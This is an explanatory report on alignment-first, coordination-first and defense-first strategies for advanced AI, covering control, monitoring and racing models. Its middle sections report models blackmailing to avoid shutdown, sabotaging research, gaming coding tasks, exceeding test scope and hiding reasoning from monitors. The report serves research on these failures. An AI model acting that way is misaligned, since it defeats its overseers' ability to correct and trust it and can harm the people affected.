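# Alignment-first, coordination-first and defense-first strategies for the transition to advanced AI

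## What does it mean to put alignment, coordination or defense first?

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence grows from a useful tool into a technology able to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers call such AI transformative. Superintelligence is more capable still, greatly outperforming the best human experts at virtually every task. Experts disagree widely about timelines, the estimates of when either will arrive. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI or binding human control of it within hours of one another on 30 November 2026.

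Some plans for a safe transition to advanced AI start with making AI systems do what people want (alignment), others with getting rival companies and states to hold back together (coordination), and others with making society hard to harm (defense).

### What could go wrong

Loss of control is the danger most particular to AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged in February 2026 that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this, but that the systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported some evidence of AI systems using limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. Its definition of loss of control also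 covers cases where people passively cede control.

Misuse means people doing harm with AI that works as designed. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The competition itself could cause a war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. They argue that if both hold, a race raises the risk of conflict between great powers, because a rival has strong reason to fear losing it. The remaining danger is that a small group uses AI to seize power and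 dominate everyone else.

No single kind of work addresses all four risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical approaches to the first two. War and seizures of power mostly need other remedies.

### Three routes and four terms

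Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend, including when no one can check. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes how OpenAI required its Astra model to go through an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, and monitored the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning. The main difficulty is ensuring that a model behaves as intended when no one can check. Bengio and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a good test result is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks.

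Coordination means restraint or shared rules that rival companies or states adopt together, by agreement, law or deterrence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement under which states would limit training and track AI chips. Tracking matters because, with current technology, inspectors can't verify that nobody is misusing a chip unless they know where it is. BlueDot's (2025) survey of more than 50 safety plans also includes plans for a hostile form of coordination, in which states hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

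Defense means making society hard to harm, whoever holds dangerous AI, through measures such as secure software, pandemic protection and robust institutions. For example, AB 1864, a California bill that Lehane endorsed for OpenAI in September 2026, would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. Someone with AI-written instructions for a pathogen may still have to order the genetic material, and a screener can refuse the order without knowing which model wrote the instructions.

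Almost every argument about the order also involves the alignment tax, a developer's lead and racing dynamics. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance from building an AI system safely instead of as fast as possible. A developer's lead is how far ahead in time it is of its nearest competitor. If safety work adds three months, a developer with a six-month lead can do it and stay in front, but one with a one-month lead cannot. Racing dynamics are the pressure to skimp on safety because a rival may otherwise get there first.

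The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with how easy it is to prevent that harm. How AI will change this balance is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that AI will lead to some technologies that are cheap to attack with and infeasible to defend against.

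### Where the habit of comparing whole strategies came from

Much of the writing on AI risk consists of threat models, which describe how a catastrophe might come about. In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis argued for starting instead with a theory of victory. They borrowed the term from military strategy and used it to mean a description of a successful AI transition, together with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

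They argue for it partly on practical grounds. A beginner at chess can more easily learn one solid arrangement of pieces that avoids most opening traps than study every trap separately. They also worry that work against one threat can undermine work against another, and that groups that never state what success would look like may be pursuing incompatible versions of it without noticing.

Katzke and Bullock split a theory of victory into an endgame and a strategy, and set tests for each. The endgame has to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a negligible level, keep it there, and leave humanity free to change course later. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. People also have to be able to act on it, which rules out hoping for some unforeseen technical barrier. The theory as a whole should work across different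 scenarios, so it will probably be a set of conditional plans, with different actions depending, for example, on how hard alignment proves to be.

They insist on "negligible" risk because small annual risks compound, as Katzke had explained in an earlier post for Convergence Analysis, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024). Even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year compounds to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over a century. Their own benchmark, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is looser than "negligible" suggests. At a constant risk of one in 500 per year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is still about 18%.

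Their main precedent is the atomic bomb. Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, later explained that scientists had gone ahead with the weapon because there was a war on, the idea was fairly obvious, and some German scientists had probably had it too. After 1945 the pressure eased for a while, because only the United States could make the bomb until the Soviet test of 1949. In those years prominent people proposed what Katzke and Bullock regard as theories of victory.

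Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein both wanted a world authority to control nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how to establish one. Russell thought the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament nearly everywhere else, and he accepted that this might require one or two short wars. Einstein objected that a preventive war would involve a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, ruin Western Europe, and require generations of policing the Soviet Union. He preferred to found a federal world government and wait for the Soviet bloc to accept it. Edward Teller, who became known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, also supported world government at one point. Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in preventing an arms race with the Soviets, but lost his support after a disastrous meeting with Churchill.

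Neither strategy prevailed, and mutually assured destruction followed. Katzke and Bullock decline to call that a victory, since it works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally. A single precedent in which nobody carried out either plan is weak evidence about which sort of plan succeeds, but better evidence about which plans people turn to when a technology could give a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first. In that respect, the case closely resembles AI.

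The differences between nuclear weapons and advanced AI matter more for the choice between the three routes. Once physicists had dismissed the worry that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere, a country building a bomb did not have to fear losing control of it, as a developer might with a superintelligent system. So nuclear strategy had no real counterpart to the alignment problem. If that problem is bad enough, building superintelligence may not benefit anyone, including whoever builds it first.

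A nuclear bomb cannot stop another that is already on its way, but AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers. A defense-first plan is conceivable only because of this difference. But AI also has many peaceful uses, which makes restraint harder to argue for, and thieves can copy a finished model, so AI can spread much faster than warheads did.

Katzke and Bullock end up with three candidate theories of victory for AI:

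- a moratorium, in which international agreement stops AI development beyond some threshold;
- an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-equipped agency with the power to enforce security on everyone;
- defensive acceleration, in which governments and developers push protective technology ahead of dangerous technology and keep it ahead.

The moratorium is almost purely a coordination strategy, and defensive acceleration is roughly the defense route. Alignment has no theory of its own, but the leviathan depends on it, because an enforcer that its makers can't control is the catastrophe they hoped to prevent. Katzke and Bullock don't choose among the three theories, but they ask people in the field to say which one they are working toward.

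### Three meanings of "first"

Someone who says that alignment, coordination or defense should come first may be making any of three claims.

Putting one kind of work first can mean doing it earlier than the rest, often because an opportunity will close. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which the most advanced AI can help people strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities become widespread. Someone who believes in that window will want defensive work to start now, but can still think alignment is the bigger problem. People can also prepare early for a step they may take later. According to Fortune (2026), staff from several AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

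Another claim is that one route should get the next dollar and the next capable recruit. The best route can differ between money and people, because people have different skills. BlueDot points out that safe-development plans need technical researchers, international agreements need political experts, and societal resilience needs entrepreneurs. A good treaty negotiator might therefore contribute more to coordination even if the next dollar should go to alignment.

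The strongest claim is that one route is a precondition for the others. On this view, that route is the bottleneck, the unsolved problem that most limits the chance of success, and progress elsewhere helps little until it eases. In notes on how to build a safety plan, BlueDot tried laying out the transition as a series of milestones: it becomes technically possible to control transformative AI, then developers deploy only controlled systems, then those who deploy them refrain from dominating everyone else. The early steps do look like preconditions, since developers can hardly agree to deploy only aligned systems if nobody can build one. But the sequence turned out less tidy than it first appeared, because struggles over power, for instance, might break out while developers are still trying to coordinate.

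The three meanings can classify the same company differently, for example one that pays for alignment research while lobbying for international limits. OpenAI is close to being such a company. Lehane wrote that it would continue to pursue technical solutions to alignment, build defensive systems, and argue for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane gave no budget, but if most of the safety money goes to alignment researchers, the company is alignment-first by resources. It is arguably alignment-first in time as well, because Lehane named monitoring for misaligned behavior inside the laboratories as the most urgent place to start.

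OpenAI looks coordination-first when judged by what it says must happen first. Lehane says that technical work inside individual labs will not be enough. In June 2026 OpenAI had called for an international organization able to slow frontier development "so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On this view, coordination would give alignment and defense time to work. This is compatible with funding alignment now, since a company can hire alignment researchers today but can't create an international agreement by spending more.

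Statements like these are weak evidence of what a company would put first if doing so required sacrifices. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups can't. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

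### Why three routes is a simplification

Most real plans mix the routes. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project that would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. BlueDot lists combinations as a separate option, "and possibly quite a good one". For example, deterrence might stop most dangerous projects, while a resilient society withstands the few that get through.

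A single measure can also belong to more than one of these strategies. The California gene-synthesis bill is a defense, but it works by binding competing suppliers to the same rule. An AI leviathan would be an aligned system that enforces restraint.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues) divides the strategies more finely, into nine visions that differ in how far governments get involved, how centralized AI development is, and how the great powers relate to one another. Some policies hardly depend on which vision one chooses. For example, better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable in almost every vision. Widening the American lead over China looks desirable in fewer, because it is worth less to anyone trying to preserve an international balance of power.

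The three labels can still describe where a plan would fail. In the most important sense, a plan is alignment-first if it fails whenever alignment fails, even if its other parts go well. Whether it seems most worrying to depend on alignment, coordination or defense varies with how hard one expects alignment to be and how much time one thinks is left.

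## What is the case for solving technical alignment first?

The case for putting alignment first rests on four claims:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whatever governments and companies agree.
2. If that AI is misaligned and capable enough, it can defeat treaties and defenses alike.
3. If it is aligned, it can help with everything else, including coordination and defense.
4. Researchers can work on alignment now, without anyone's permission.

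If all four hold, alignment is the bottleneck, and it is also the problem on which people can start soonest.

Most of the support for the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless comes from inside the companies building it. Shah and colleagues, in their 2025 account of Google DeepMind's approach, see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human level and find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on aligning the first systems with human-expert abilities, adds that developers can't count on having time to understand alignment fully, because regulation is thin, competition is strong and the potential benefits are immense. Neither source shows that an agreement couldn't stop development. The claim is also partly self-fulfilling, since a treaty becomes less likely when the people best placed to argue for one assume it will fail.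 But alignment methods are worth having ready even if there is only a fair chance that nobody agrees to stop.

Suppose two states agree to limit how capable their AI systems may be, and both comply. If a system below the limit already pursues goals that nobody intended, the treaty offers no protection against it. Defenders have a similar problem once AI systems write their software patches and monitor their networks, because one of those systems may be misaligned. But this argument depends heavily on how capable the misaligned system is, since ordinary security measures can contain one that is no cleverer than the people guarding it.

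An aligned system could find and fix software flaws, help design tools for verifying a treaty, and work on aligning its successors. Shah and colleagues list rapid patching of critical infrastructure as a measure against misuse. They also point out that if developers can align a model to any chosen target, regulators can require behavior that is hard to define precisely. But an aligned system helps with other problems only if its developers or users want it to and rivals adopt the same methods.

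The claim that alignment research needs no one's permission is the least controversial, though slightly too strong. Researchers don't need a foreign government's consent to run an experiment, but a few companies own the most capable models and decide who may study their inner workings.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defense

Shah and colleagues designed their approach so that a developer could implement it at short notice. They prefer methods that fit into current training over ones that might offer firmer theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They also assume that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort invested. This would let developers test a safety method on one generation of models before relying on it for a slightly stronger one. Progress could still become very fast in calendar time if AI systems speed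 up research.

To prevent misuse, the developer first tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, using tasks that stand in for real harm. The model needs special safeguards only if it scores above a set threshold. In that case, the developer protects it from theft, trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, and can limit access to vetted customers. A separate team then attacks these safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work. The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Shah and colleagues concede that, although such attacks measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, nobody yet knows how to estimate overall risk from that measurement.

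They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. One of their examples is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though it has information showing they are wrong. This is hard to train away, because a supervisor who can't spot a wrong answer will reward it.

The first line of defense is to build an aligned model by using AI to help people supervise it. For example, a second model might point out the weakest step in an argument, so that a person has to judge only that step. Shah and colleagues call this amplified oversight. The developer trains the model on the resulting judgments and works out which situations need oversight for the model to behave well in every situation.

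In the other line of defense, which researchers call AI control, developers assume that this training has failed. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. But if they use the monitor's judgments to train the model, the model may learn to hide bad behavior rather than stop it.

The approach covers systems that match or beat 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so their plan is for the part of the transition just before superintelligence.

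### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's "bumpers" proposal, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, is based on the premise that researchers are unlikely to learn in time how to predict whether an attempt at alignment will work. They may still be able to notice when an attempt has failed and try again.

The developer trains a model in the usual way and audits it at several points with many methods. Some auditors examine the model's internal activity, and others try to provoke it into misbehaving. If they find a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause in the training records and data, rewinds training to a point before the fault, changes something and retrains. Once the audits stop finding problems, the developer releases the model but keeps monitoring it, and repeats the process if another warning sign appears. In a modest example Anthropic gives from its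 own work, tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model scoring well on coding tasks without doing what was intended, and adjustments to training partly fixed this.

The plan is a bet that the loop will end after reasonably few rounds, and that a model which gets through it is very likely aligned. A little arithmetic shows when the bet is a good one. Let p be the chance that one training attempt produces an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model which has passed is really aligned is

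p / (p + (1 − p)m).

Suppose the audits miss 1% of misaligned models. A model that passes is then 99% likely to be aligned if half of all training attempts succeed, but only about 50% likely if one attempt in a hundred does. A long run of failed attempts should therefore worry a developer even when the next model passes, because it suggests that training rarely succeeds.

The calculation is also generous, since it holds m fixed. Each time the developer changes the training and tries again, the process selects somewhat for models that the audits can't catch. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent and varied audits might run the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that one with two or three audits might be unlucky after a handful of rounds. Variety also matters because audits can share blind spots. Six audits that each miss half of all misaligned models would together miss one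 in 64 if their failures were independent, but they would still miss half if they all had the same blind spot.

Unlike many alignment plans, this one covers what to do if it fails. If attempts keep failing in consistent ways, the developer should change plans and explain as well as possible why alignment looks intractable. But each retry may be slow and expensive, and Anthropic accepts that the plan then depends on competition and regulation leaving enough time.

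### Having AI do the alignment research

Neither plan extends far beyond human-level systems. Many supporters of alignment-first expect AI to do the remaining alignment research. People would align the first expert-level AI researchers well enough to trust their work, and those systems would find out how to align their more capable successors. Automated alignment research is central to the overall picture of solving alignment in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025), and it is also the last step of the bumpers plan. It would leave people with a much smaller task. They would need to work out how to reach a safe handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work, rather than how to align a superintelligence themselves.

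AI systems can already do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to fix, including deception and flattery of the user, all measurable with public benchmarks. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model on a single chip, and used the scores to improve its next attempt. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced methods that did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to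 start from didn't help.

AI is also leading a growing share of AI research in general. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate doesn't separate alignment work from other research and development.

That gap is one reason for the objection that automated alignment research is a prediction and not a plan. Companies will give alignment research to AI because AI is fast and cheap, the same reason they give it everything else. That prediction doesn't settle what evidence would justify the handoff, how much of the AI labor should go to safety instead of capabilities, or what to do if the AI researchers report that they need five more years. The audits in the bumpers plan partly answer the question about evidence,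 and the plan gives a rule for repeated failure, but it doesn't reserve any of the labor for safety.

The harder part of the objection is that some alignment research is difficult to check. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that have benchmarks, so that an objective score rather than a fallible person would decide whether a fix worked. They contrast these with problems that have no such score, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on such problems, because the people judging its work may miss its mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study, likewise calls measuring the success of alignment research enormously challenging, although benchmarks can quantify common failures. The experiment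 is therefore good evidence that AI can do the measurable part of alignment research, but aligning a superintelligence mostly involves problems that can't be measured this way.

A defender can reply that the prediction is still useful if it is right, because it gives people the narrower goal of building an AI researcher they can trust. Current models offer some evidence of how close that goal is.

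### How well alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so the most important question is whether good behavior in training carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using a failure that Anthropic had already found. When fictional scenarios gave Claude 4 models a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, the models sometimes acted unethically.

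The researchers traced this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then gave different kinds of extra training to Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

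| Extra training data | Tokens (word pieces) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| The AI resists temptations like those in the test | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of correct behavior alone did surprisingly little. Including reasons made most of the difference. The advice data worked even though the person, not the AI, faced the dilemma, and it used one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest dataset. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution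 and stories of AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The most important result for the bumpers plan is that training on data resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, on which the model trained with advice data did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who uses this kind of training may stop the test from detecting a fault while leaving most of the fault in place.

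Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also show why examples of good behavior are not enough. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on the examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the specification, so a developer who looks only at the examples can't tell which values a model will take from them. But explaining the intended values first gives the developer some influence over the result, and Li and colleagues used the method to substantially reduce misbehavior by agents.

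Later reports from Anthropic are less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the May experiments, which found that some methods generalized well on one family of tests with older models. Lindsey's view is a general judgment, not an experimental result, but it draws on seven more months of experience and is probably the better guide to the overall state of the field.

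An incident during outside testing also weighs against optimism. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The conditions were unusual, so this 21% rate doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in normal use. But the incident makes it harder to say that wide use of AI systems has revealed no deep divergence from their developers' intentions, an observation the bumpers essay relied on.

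### Models that reason less visibly

DeepMind and Anthropic both count on being able to catch problems that training fails to prevent. Developers have had an unusual advantage in doing this because many models write out their reasoning before they act. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AISI, developers now typically monitor an AI system by having another one review its actions and written reasoning.

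The advantage is shrinking. The institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that "alignment is not solved". It finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Models are also becoming more aware of tests. The same article reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation.

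In its case for the bumpers plan, Anthropic argued that no early system could get past all the audits, partly because such a system could not do much more unwritten reasoning than the models of the time if trends in model design continued. That assumption looks much weaker after a roughly sevenfold increase in the difficulty of the problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning.

The cause seems to be the same progress that makes models useful. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without writing when the underlying model predicts text better, and that some changes in architecture strengthen this effect. They also found that later stages of training can give a model more control over what it writes. They call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well people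 can monitor a model, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers more evidence that better text prediction is linked to the problem. If the link is real, developers can't expect the problem to go away as models improve.

Developers may be able to counter the loss of informative reasoning in models. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. The stage uses no monitor, which avoids teaching the model to please one. It improved monitoring in all three kinds of test model whose reasoning had become less informative, and also helped with models that nobody had degraded. These experiments don't show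 whether a leading developer could do the same with a frontier model at an alignment tax it would accept. Lindsey describes a different response at Anthropic, where the interpretability team is giving more of its effort to methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, and less to its old aim of understanding neural networks completely.

### From current models to superintelligence

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about future systems. Given a choice between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would each reach after ideal reflection, Hubinger would probably pick Claude's.

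Current results don't settle the matter, partly because people can still recognize the failures being studied. Anyone reading a transcript can see that blackmail is wrong, so Kutasov and colleagues could count how often it happened, train against it and count again. A superintelligence might propose a drug, a treaty or a design for its own successor that no person could assess, leaving researchers with no reliable way to count failures. Anthropic expects both halves of the bumpers bet to weaken at that level, with existing training methods less likely to produce an aligned model and an audit that found nothing less reassuring.

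The results are more informative about the first handoff, to systems of roughly expert level, than about later ones. They give some grounds for hope about that first step, because researchers found the cause of a known failure and nearly eliminated it with a small amount of text. After that, each generation would have to align the next. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that five would all succeed would be about 77%. Better AI researchers might raise the odds at each step, but a hidden fault in an early generation could spoil all the later ones.

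Researchers can study this chain on a small scale before anyone depends on it. In an earlier experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude looked for ways to let weak AI models supervise the training of stronger ones, much as people would have to supervise a superintelligence. How far such experiments apply depends heavily on whether progress is as continuous as DeepMind assumes. If each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, its supervisors can learn from the previous round, but if automated research produces a sudden jump, they will face a system quite unlike any they have tested their methods on.

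## Why might racing make coordination the first problem?

An alignment method reduces risk only if the developers of the most powerful systems use it. When the method carries an alignment tax, competition can lead developers to skip it even though everyone knows it works.

Suppose two evenly matched companies are racing to build a powerful system. A known method would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%, but using it would take three months. Each company values its own safe success at 1 and every other outcome at 0.

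- If both companies use the method, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner has a 95% chance of success. The race is then worth 0.475 to each.
- If only one uses it, the other finishes first and gets 0.8, and the careful company gets nothing.
- If neither uses it, each gets 0.4.

Each company does better by skipping the method, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 0.4 when they could have had 0.475. A more effective method wouldn't necessarily help. Even if it removed the risk entirely, each company would get only 0.5 if both used it, and a company that skipped it while the other used it would still get 0.8. A method that took no extra time would solve the problem, and so would a way for the companies to hold each other to using the slow method.

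The outcome also depends on how much the companies mind losing. If each valued a rival's safe success at 0.9, using the method would be worth about 0.90 to each when both used it, and skipping it while the other used it would be worth 0.8. A company that trusted its rival to use the method would therefore use it too. But if it expected its rival to skip the method, skipping would be worth 0.76 and using it 0.72, so the companies would still need some reason to trust each other.

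### A leader with a rival close behind

In that example a company either uses the method or doesn't, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care which of them succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

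Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower lets it win, the follower gets s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, so winning is worth almost s − d. The follower therefore holds back only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

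The leader can maintain a safety level of at most d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between teams, or total safety if d/e is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the maximum is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

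In the 80% case, the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the follower. If the follower could bind itself not to overtake, the leader would take every precaution, and the payoffs would rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. Both would be five times better off without any advance in alignment. But an unenforced promise wouldn't be enough, because once the leader had chosen total safety, the follower could overtake it at a safety level just under 0.9.

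Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is random, anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race, so skimping on safety gains little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and the highest enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
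| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a race, the risk rises with the number of teams and with how much each team knows about its own progress and its rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, gains a reason to cut back on safety.

Both patterns have exceptions. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk when µ is high, because only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

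### When a leader would rather wait

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and there is no finish line or prize. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

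In one possible equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits until either its rival or safety catches up. Once the firms are level, they pause until safety has caught up and then advance at the same rate as the threshold. If safety is too far behind, though, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

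Pacing requires the risk to be high enough. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own capability, and β the rate at which they fall with its rival's. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, there are three cases:

- When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

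The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing instead of pacing. If racing adds 20 percentage points a year to their growth, they can sustain pacing only if the hazard is at least 20% a year, which is about an 18% chance of disaster within a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk that the public would find intolerable may be too small to slow them down.

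In the middle case, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, while its rival races, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 (relative to its starting profits) by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going. An agreement might need little enforcement here, since each firm would mainly need assurance that the other will slow down too.

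Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a new system for a time L before deploying it, it can cheat and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. With g = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives the firm a lead of three months of full-speed work. In the middle case, pacing survives only if L is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh see value in outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased systems.

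Transparency probably helps more than it hurts, because AI companies release and revise systems continually. This lets them respond to each other, so they can use information to catch cheating as well as to decide how much safety to give up. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information seems to conflict with this, but it concerns teams that choose only once and so can't use information to catch cheating.

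### How much of the danger comes from the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the problem using a model in which three labs advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

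| Scenario | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
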